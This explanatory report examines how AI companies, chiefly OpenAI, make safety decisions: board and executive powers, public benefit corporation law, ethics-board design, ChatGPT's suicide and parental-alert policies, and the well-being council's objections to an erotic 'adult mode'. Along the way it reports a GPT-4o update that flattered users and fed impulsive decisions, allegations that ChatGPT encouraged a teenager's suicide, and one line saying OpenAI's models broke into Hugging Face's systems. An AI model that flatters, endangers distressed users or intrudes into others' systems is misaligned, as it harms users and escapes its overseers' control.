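# Who decides on safety policy at AI companies: outside ethics advisers, executives and boards

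## Who advises, who decides and who reviews in an AI company

AI companies write rules for how their products should behave and for when a new model is safe enough to release. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, face questions such as how much help a model may give with biology and what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide. Few of these questions are purely technical, and companies often consult ethicists, clinicians and other outside advisers, who are neither employees nor directors and may serve individually or on a council. Their role is nearly always advisory, so the company may legally ignore their recommendations. An executive usually makes the final decision, and a board of directors can sometimes overrule it.

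### From staff to shareholders

Delaware corporate law governs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors either manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. In a large company, the board nearly always directs others. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). The board's main power over executives, including the chief executive, is the ability to replace them.

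Staff and internal review groups sit below the executives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the levels connect. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the test results and reports on safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above Leadership, can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different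 course.

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The people who have examined the evidence most closely have no veto, and the person they advise appoints them.

These details come from the April 2025 version of the framework and may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

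By default, shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them with or without cause. But a charter may give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and then only that class votes on removing those directors without cause. This can let a body with a modest financial stake control a board. At Anthropic, a body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects members of the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when this structure took effect in October 2025.

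How much independence this provides is debatable. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, objects that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the parent's board consists largely of the directors it is supposed to supervise. In an earlier review, the campaign noted that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors but shares the right to remove them.

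Outside advisers have no fixed place in this chain. Under Delaware's rules, a director who relies in good faith on a carefully chosen expert is "fully protected", but the expert gains no power over the board, which can disregard the advice. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Directors do, however, have a legal duty of oversight.

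### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of users or the public only so far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to a law firm's briefing, Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026). A chatbot's users would seem to be among the people materially affected. A public benefit corporation's board would therefore have a stronger legal justification than a conventional board for giving up revenue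 to protect them.

The directors' balancing duty is hard to enforce. They owe it to the company and its shareholders, and a user who suffers harm cannot invoke it. A director meets the duty with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In October 2025, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which made 2% of OpenAI Group worth roughly $10 billion. For a company on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a listing would allow many more shareholders to sue.

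The statute also requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Since 2020, Cooley notes, a company has not needed a supermajority of shareholders to give up its public benefit status.

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026. Investors in a privately held public benefit corporation had taken convertible debt that would raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors who sell control of such a company cannot simply pursue the best price for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary corporation would have to. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude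 that an informed and disinterested board should have "significant protection and flexibility". But the plaintiffs complained mainly about money, so the ruling leaves open what a court would do with directors who had neglected the public benefit.

So the corporate form allows directors to do more but requires little of them. OpenAI describes it as requiring the company to advance its mission, which is stronger than the statute's wording about balance. OpenAI is under a stricter rule for safety, but that rule comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained it as a condition of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain explains that on safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

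### Four powers that go by the name of oversight

When a company says that a council or committee "oversees" its safety work, it can mean very different things. The weakest meaning is that the company consults the body before deciding, and even this is often optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, provides that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", wording that permits consultation but doesn't require it.

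An advisory body has more influence if the decision-maker must answer its recommendations with reasons. The decision-maker can still refuse, but has to leave a record that others can check later. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes close to this. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and promises to publish the company's own reasoning for major releases. However, its decision-making rules don't require Leadership to explain to the group why it rejected a recommendation.

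The power to block is different because the company cannot proceed until the body holding that power is satisfied. The Safety and Security Committee has had a similar power over releases since before the restructuring. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee has authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

Review can also take place after the event. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, can overturn Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. This is a strong form of review because Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's rulings, whereas a weak form ends in a report. Both may improve things for the next user, but neither can undo an injury that has already happened.

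### Designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues use "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and they break its design into five choices. They reason from a handful of boards that existed by 2023, without measuring results, so their judgments about what reduces risk are informed expectations. They focus on harm to large groups of people, but most of the choices arise just as much for a council that advises on chatbots and mental health.

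The first is what the board is for. It might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. A board can do several of these. Other teams may start to rely on the board and check less carefully themselves, which is most dangerous when the board has time for only a cursory review.

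A company can set up a board by contracting with a separate entity or by forming a group of its own employees. An external board is more independent, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions, but the board takes longer to find out what is happening inside the company. An internal board hears more about what is happening there, but management can disband it, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice.

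Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments to a board can determine whether it survives. They lean towards having a formation committee make them, and they would bar a company from removing members over the substance of their decisions. Seniority helps most on boards that can only advise, since executives may take a well-known expert more seriously. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work, and a member who gives an hour or two a week cannot examine a difficult case in depth.

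A high quorum can leave an ethics board unable to act, and a board that meets only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. It matters more whether the board's decisions are binding. Even if a contract makes them binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that defies the board is liability for breach, and the contract may let the directors override a decision anyway. In 2023 the three researchers could find only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and they expected most companies to resist creating another. An advisory board has to rely on publicity and the threat of resignation, and perhaps on pressure from employees or shareholders.

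The last choice is how the board gets money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage, which is why Meta funds its board through a trust, several years in advance. Information is harder to secure. The company can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long one, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to develop their own sources among the staff. Access to information may matter as much as formal authority, because a board can't in practice veto a decision it first hears about from the newspapers.

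They regard an ethics board as an extra "layer of defense", not a substitute for directors, auditors and risk staff, whose work it mostly supports or duplicates. Its value depends heavily on who sits on it.

### Releasing a model and running a product

Companies make two kinds of safety decision, and the powers just described do not apply equally to both. The first is whether to release a model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made such a decision on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The second is how a product already on the market should treat its users. One example is a crisis-response policy, which sets out what a company's chatbot and staff do when a user appears to be at risk of suicide or of harming others.

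OpenAI handles different kinds of harm through separate channels. Its Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion risks from it in the April 2025 revision and now handles them partly through its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and partly through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, with a definition that includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One user's suicide falls far below both thresholds, and separate deaths would not be added together under the second because each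 is its own incident.

OpenAI sets the bar high because it wants the gravest risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it states that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. But the procedure that runs from the Safety Advisory Group through the chief executive to the board is for the gravest risks. Neither framework sets out an equivalent one for deciding what ChatGPT should tell a suicidal teenager.

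It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee could block a change to the crisis-response policy. Its approval right covers "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of those words. Under a broad reading the committee could block the change, but under a narrow one it might never hear of it. The two kinds of decision also overlap in practice, because a new model may treat distressed users differently from the old one even if nobody meant to change the policy.

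Anyone trying to establish who was responsible for a contested decision, of either kind, can ask five questions about it:

1. Whom did the company consult, and had it already made up its mind?
2. Who decided? A named executive is a better answer than "the company".
3. Who could have overruled the decision, and did they know about it in time?
4. Who reviewed it afterwards, and could they change anything?
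5. Who answered for it, and to whom? Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named himself as the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's rules, but a court, a regulator or a board would have to make that cost him something.

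## How OpenAI set its rules for conversations about suicide

In a September 2025 interview, the American commentator Tucker Carlson asked Altman who had decided what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Altman replied that OpenAI had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" and other people who think about the ethics of technology, and that "at the end we had to make some decisions." The company wrote those decisions down in its Model Spec. When Carlson asked for the names of the people who had made them, Altman mentioned a "model behavior team" but would not identify its members. He said Carlson should hold him accountable instead, because he and the board could each overrule the team's decisions.

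OpenAI has not disclosed who the philosophers were or what they advised. Pederson (2025), who teaches moral philosophy at Boston University, describes in *Sam Altman’s terrible reason for letting ChatGPT talk to teens about suicide* asking the company for a list and getting no response. Outsiders can't tell whether the hundreds of philosophers gave long interviews or filled in a form, whether they agreed with one another, or whether OpenAI changed any rules because of them.

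Altman also described a "debate process with the world", in which users had sometimes persuaded OpenAI that a restriction blocked something valuable. He said that he did not want to impose his own morality, that ChatGPT allows things he disagrees with, and that it should reflect something like a weighted average of its users' moral views. But when Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do, Altman answered that individual users should be free to hold that belief without ChatGPT calling them immoral. Tolerating each user's views can conflict with following the average view, so someone has to choose between the two and decide how to weight the average.

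Altman said that ChatGPT would repeatedly point users who talked about suicide to a hotline, but that OpenAI would not call the authorities. He thought it "very reasonable" to start calling the authorities when a young person talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach the parents, though this was not yet OpenAI's final position. He was also inclined to have ChatGPT refuse some questions from minors and fragile adults, even when they said they were writing fiction or doing medical research. For terminally ill adults in countries where assisted dying is legal, he could imagine ChatGPT presenting it as an option, but he said he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind.

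### From the Raine lawsuit to the rules of late 2026

Carlson had in mind the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in late August. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* describes the suit as the first wrongful-death action against the company. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. If they are right, a decision at OpenAI, and not just a malfunction, led to his death. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused the death.

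The same week, OpenAI described its existing policy in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Since early 2023, it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people towards help. Human reviewers could refer cases to the police if they involved an imminent threat to others, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It also admitted that its safety training could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

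On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had then promised to add new protections for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year. One measure, which OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, was to send conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

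The largest policy change came on 16 September, six days after the Carlson interview and shortly before a Senate hearing at which bereaved parents testified. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm." Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's policy had been not to call the police about self-harm. Altman wrote that safety, privacy and freedom conflict, and that OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers. Adults keep more freedom, so ChatGPT may help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should refuse a teenager the same request.

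OpenAI had already softened the promise by 29 September. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the launch of alerts for parents who had linked their account to their child's. When software flags a conversation, a small team of trained reviewers reads it. If they see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message and a phone notification. But OpenAI was still "working on the right process and circumstances" for contacting the police or other emergency services.

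In May 2026, OpenAI gave adults a voluntary version. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets a user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The alert gives only a general reason and no transcript. The feature protects only people who have found it and opted in, and Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up could be difficult for someone already in crisis.

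In August 2026, OpenAI began automatically placing users in a teenage mode if they gave an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimated that they were under 18. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) links this mode to the Under-18 Principles in the Model Spec and announces new parental alerts about eating disorders.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the rules for parents in force in late October 2026. An alert goes out only after reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but the parent learns of it if the teenager does so. OpenAI tells parents to call the emergency services themselves if they think their child is in immediate danger. The page doesn't mention OpenAI making that call, so it is unclear whether Altman's promise ever took effect. The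 alerts also cover fewer users than he promised. He wrote about any user under 18, but parents who have never linked an account get no alert, and OpenAI may have no way to reach them.

The company cited different advisers for each of these steps:

| Date | Step | Who announced it | Whose advice they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | No police referrals for self-harm | OpenAI | More than 90 unnamed physicians in over 30 countries |
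| 16 September 2025 | Promise to contact parents, then the authorities | Altman, by name | "Experts" |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental alerts; emergency contact still under discussion | OpenAI | Unnamed experts, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact for adults | OpenAI | Its physician network, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, the American Psychological Association |
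| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI | Developmental science and unnamed experts |

Altman signed only one of the five announcements. It made the biggest change from earlier policy but gave the vaguest account of who had advised him. When an announcement names an organisation that gave advice, readers can at least ask that organisation for its view. Common Sense Media called the parental controls "a good starting point" in September 2025. A year later, its research arm tested the teenage mode with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the launch, and advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT at all.

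The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised, but missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering any parental alerts. Only accounts that had been used for such conversations for weeks triggered alerts. Accounts that testers registered as adult never switched to the teenage mode, even after the user claimed to be 13. The institute receives some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

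OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited the several hours a new link takes to become active. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's objection could explain some of the missing alerts from the new accounts, but not the missed crisis referrals, which don't depend on a parent's account. Common Sense Media had influence over the design and could publish its criticism afterwards, but it could not hold the product back.

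### What the clinicians did

OpenAI's fullest account of outside advice is *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company had assembled a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had helped with mental health research over the previous few months. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and others analysed ChatGPT's responses, rated their safety or commented on the general approach. The 170 includes anyone who did at least one of these things, so we can't tell how many helped set the rules themselves.

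The company describes a five-step process in which it maps the possible harms, starts to measure them, reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts, retrains the model, and measures again. So the experts review a problem that OpenAI has already framed. A clinician who writes an ideal answer can still directly affect what the model learns. But the experts' agreement that OpenAI had picked the right areas to work on is weaker evidence than their own choice of those areas would have been.

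OpenAI reported three results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

- In real use, the rate of responses that fell short of its standard dropped by an estimated 65% compared with the version of GPT-5 from mid-August.
- On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, an automated grader found that 91% of the new model's responses met the standard, up from 77%.
- Clinicians who rated 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

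OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad answers, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News misread the second figure as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only the relative fall of 65%, which could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o probably also overstates what the autumn's work achieved, because OpenAI had already said in August that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o did.

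All three results also measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own description of a good answer. If the description is wrong, a model can score better without helping anyone. None of the results show whether fewer users came to harm.

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman reported that month. With the billion weekly users OpenAI reported by September 2026, the same rate would give 1.5 million, though the rate may have changed since. OpenAI stressed that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate could change considerably.

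In the Carlson interview, Altman had said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week worldwide and that if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it first (Roytburg, 2025, *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*). This is a guess, since it assumes that people who die are about as likely to be users as anyone else, and that they raised the subject. Compared with the 1.2 million users who show signs of planning each week, his estimate would mean that hundreds show such signs for each one who dies, and OpenAI has to decide how many of them to report.

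False alarms make this harder. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show these signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, 15 show the signs and the detector finds 13 or 14 of them, but it also flags about 100 who don't. Nearly nine in ten flags are mistakes, and with 800 million users, about 8 million people would be wrongly flagged each week. A stricter test would intrude on fewer people but miss more of those in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and has human reviewers check flags before a parent is notified.

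Clinicians can inform that choice, but they don't always agree with each other. When several of them judged whether the same response was desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI called this agreement "fair".

If one psychiatrist wants ChatGPT to keep a suicidal user talking and another wants it to give a hotline number and stop, OpenAI can train the model towards either answer, or towards a compromise that neither recommended. It might follow the majority, the more cautious clinician, or the one whose view fits its own principles. Each of these is a policy, and OpenAI can't determine from the ratings which to adopt. Any choice will have some clinical support, so the company can truthfully say that experts guided its decision.

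More agreement among clinicians also wouldn't settle the whole decision. Clinicians may be able to estimate how often an alert would prevent a death, or how many teenagers would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew a parent might hear of it. But how much privacy to give up for a given chance of saving a life is a moral question. Doctors and therapists have rules about when to break confidentiality, though they wrote them for patients they know, and a company reading flagged chats has much less information about the user.

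### When testers had doubts

That spring, OpenAI had already had to choose between acting on experts' unease and acting on favourable numbers. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

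In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision but did not say who had made it.

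OpenAI promised to start explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and said problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try a model early and comment on it. This was a real concession to the testers, because the company would no longer set aside their doubts for lack of numbers. But the testers still had no veto. OpenAI would decide whether a doubt was serious enough to block a release, and it did not name who would give the approval.

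Internal evidence could also be slow to reach decision-makers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe a study in which OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The suggestion made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

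Altman could have overruled the product team on break reminders, but only if someone had told him about the disagreement. He did have another warning in March 2025, when he and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI released the sycophantic update the following month.

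### Whether one accountable executive is enough

There is a good case for having one person take responsibility. Experts will disagree, and privacy, freedom and safety will conflict no matter how many experts a company consults. If a company attributes a decision to a team, 170 clinicians and hundreds of philosophers, then in practice nobody is accountable for it. Altman's answer also shields junior staff from public anger over rules they may have drafted but did not have the final say on. And an executive can act quickly, as Altman showed when, within three weeks, he reversed the policy on calling the authorities.

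But Altman can take responsibility in an interview without facing any consequences. To hold someone accountable, another person or body has to be able to demand an explanation and impose a penalty if the explanation is poor. Pederson comes close to this objection. He thinks Altman's talk of freedom is a plea for deregulation, and wants regulators to stop him. His reading of Altman's motives is speculative, but regulation would give someone the power to insist on an explanation, which the interviewer lacked.

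Users can do little beyond leaving, and ChatGPT gained roughly 200 million weekly users between October 2025 and September 2026, while the Raine case was public knowledge. The board can dismiss Altman, and he mentioned its power to overrule him, but it can only correct a crisis-response policy it knows about. That leaves the courts, where the Raines have named Altman personally as a defendant alongside the company, and several states have since sued OpenAI. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over documents and pay damages, but it starts after the harm. Its outcome also depends on legal fault, so a judge may never have to decide whether OpenAI struck the right balance between a teenager's privacy and safety.

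Altman's statement has some value even without a penalty attached. He has said publicly that he can overrule the people who write ChatGPT's rules, so he can't easily claim later that he had no control over the rules. His promise to contact the authorities about suicidal minors is a fair test of that value. He signed it himself, and thirteen months later OpenAI's guidance for parents did not include it. If the company dropped the idea, it may have had good reasons, such as the number of false alarms or the danger of sending police to a frightened teenager's home, but the philosophers and clinicians Altman consulted can't make him disclose them.

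## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chat

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI named eight people to its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which would advise it on users' well-being. The philosophers and physicians who advised the company had been anonymous, so outsiders could not compare their recommendations with its decisions. That comparison became possible for the council in March 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported how its members had reacted to a plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT.

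Most of the members study how technology affects mental health, particularly in young people. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists these six:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who researches young people's use of social media
- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor at Georgia Tech who studies online technology and mental health
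- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who co-founded a company that makes mental health games
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation, The California Endowment

The council's task is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help it define a healthy relationship with a chatbot for people of different ages. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally. Some had helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and how and in what tone to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The full council first met, in person, the week before the announcement. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations.

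OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," so the council's role is advisory. The company chose the members and promised to share what came out of the work, but it didn't commit to publishing their recommendations or giving its reasons when it rejected one.

ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relayed a complaint from the technology site Ars Technica that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, even though the Raines were suing the company over their son's death. A month earlier, more than forty experts had called for such specialists to have a role. OpenAI pointed to its separate network of physicians, which includes people who work in crisis intervention. This answers part of the complaint, since clinicians in the network help shape and test ChatGPT's responses, but OpenAI turns to the council for advice on its broader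 approach to well-being.

The published demands of the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, give some idea of what such a specialist might have said. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the foundation asks companies to work with independent experts and submit to mandatory audits, with checks for conflicts of interest. It also says chatbots should never simulate "friendship, romance, or therapy" for users of any age, which would be hard to reconcile with offering an erotic chatbot.

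### Altman's announcement

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow "erotica for verified adults". Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* quotes his reasoning that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most restrictions. The company did not publish its main figures on mental health conversations until two weeks later.

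According to the Journal, Altman had not warned his employees about the post. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that it frustrated people inside the company, partly because of its timing. No account of the episode suggests that he asked the council first.

When the investor Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others criticised the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also promised to treat users in a mental health crisis differently. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which only adults may watch. He had made the same distinction between adults and teenagers a month earlier.

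Altman also had commercial reasons for allowing erotic chat. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Cleo Abram that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth" and that OpenAI had so far resisted adding one, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University, said in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was earning little from subscriptions and that erotic content would bring it "quick money". Altman may well have believed in the principle and also wanted the revenue.

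### What the members said in January

OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as "adult mode", in January 2026. The members unanimously objected, arguing that erotic conversations could lead users to develop an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the feature. The council had no suicide-prevention specialist, but one member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

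The Decoder's summary opens by calling the council's opposition a vote, but it goes on to describe objections at a briefing, and OpenAI's announcement had not given the council a vote. The company had already told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. They could still have influenced the design, but OpenAI was no longer asking them whether to build erotic chat.

Some employees had similar worries about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users giving up real relationships for the chatbot. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed the plan, in early January after she took a leave of absence. The company says she discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, calls the dismissal "shady", but the order of events doesn't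 establish that Beiermeister's opposition caused it.

OpenAI said little publicly about emotional dependence. A spokeswoman described the planned output as "smut rather than pornography", and the feature would produce only text at launch. Leaving out images, audio and video reduces the risk of sexual pictures of real people, a problem Elon Musk's company xAI had already faced. It does much less to prevent emotional dependence, since people can become attached to ChatGPT through text alone. OpenAI's only reported answer to that concern was that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world.

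It's also unclear who at OpenAI answered to the council. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, headed the company's mental health work in late 2025, according to *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). But the accounts of the January briefing don't identify the executive who told the members the plan would go ahead, and they don't mention the board of directors.

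### Telling adults from minors

Altman had promised erotica for verified adults, but OpenAI relied mainly on software that estimates a user's age rather than on a firm identity check. The Journal reported that at one point this software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access to erotica, though many would never have looked for it.

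Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its age-estimation system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an industry standard for estimating age doesn't determine how many errors a company should accept for a particular use. Letting a 15-year-old into a sexual conversation is a worse error than showing the same child the wrong homework settings.

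A company can let fewer minors through by demanding more certainty before it treats someone as an adult, but then it shuts out more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, of whom roughly 800 million would have been adults. If a stricter test wrongly blocked 5% of those adults, 40 million people would have to prove their age or go without. Identity documents would settle most of these cases, but some adults would refuse to give up that much privacy for erotica. Engineers can measure this trade-off, and the council could have advised on it, but someone at OpenAI had to decide how strict to make the test.

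The 12% figure also may not fully reflect the members' second objection, that teenagers would get around the checks on purpose. A test on ordinary accounts could miss that. The Financial Times later reported an error rate of about 10%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) takes to mean one in ten users of any age. That figure can't show whether the system had improved, because it doesn't measure the share of minors who pass as adults.

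Age-checking was still weak when OpenAI introduced its teenage mode in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the mode rules out romantic language and implied feelings for every user OpenAI can identify as under 18. But in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, giving an adult's age at sign-up was enough to avoid the mode. The Jed Foundation had warned against relying on self-reported birthdays.

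### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from two newspaper investigations, the Journal's and the Financial Times's. Other outlets mostly repeat them, so ten articles that agree do not amount to ten confirmations. OpenAI has itself confirmed only part of the story:

| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Altman promises erotica for verified adults, with a launch due in December | His own post |
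| January 2026 | The council objects unanimously | The Journal |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again to work on things that matter to more users | OpenAI |
| Later in March 2026 | OpenAI still supports the principle but says that "getting the experience right will take more time" | OpenAI, to the Journal |
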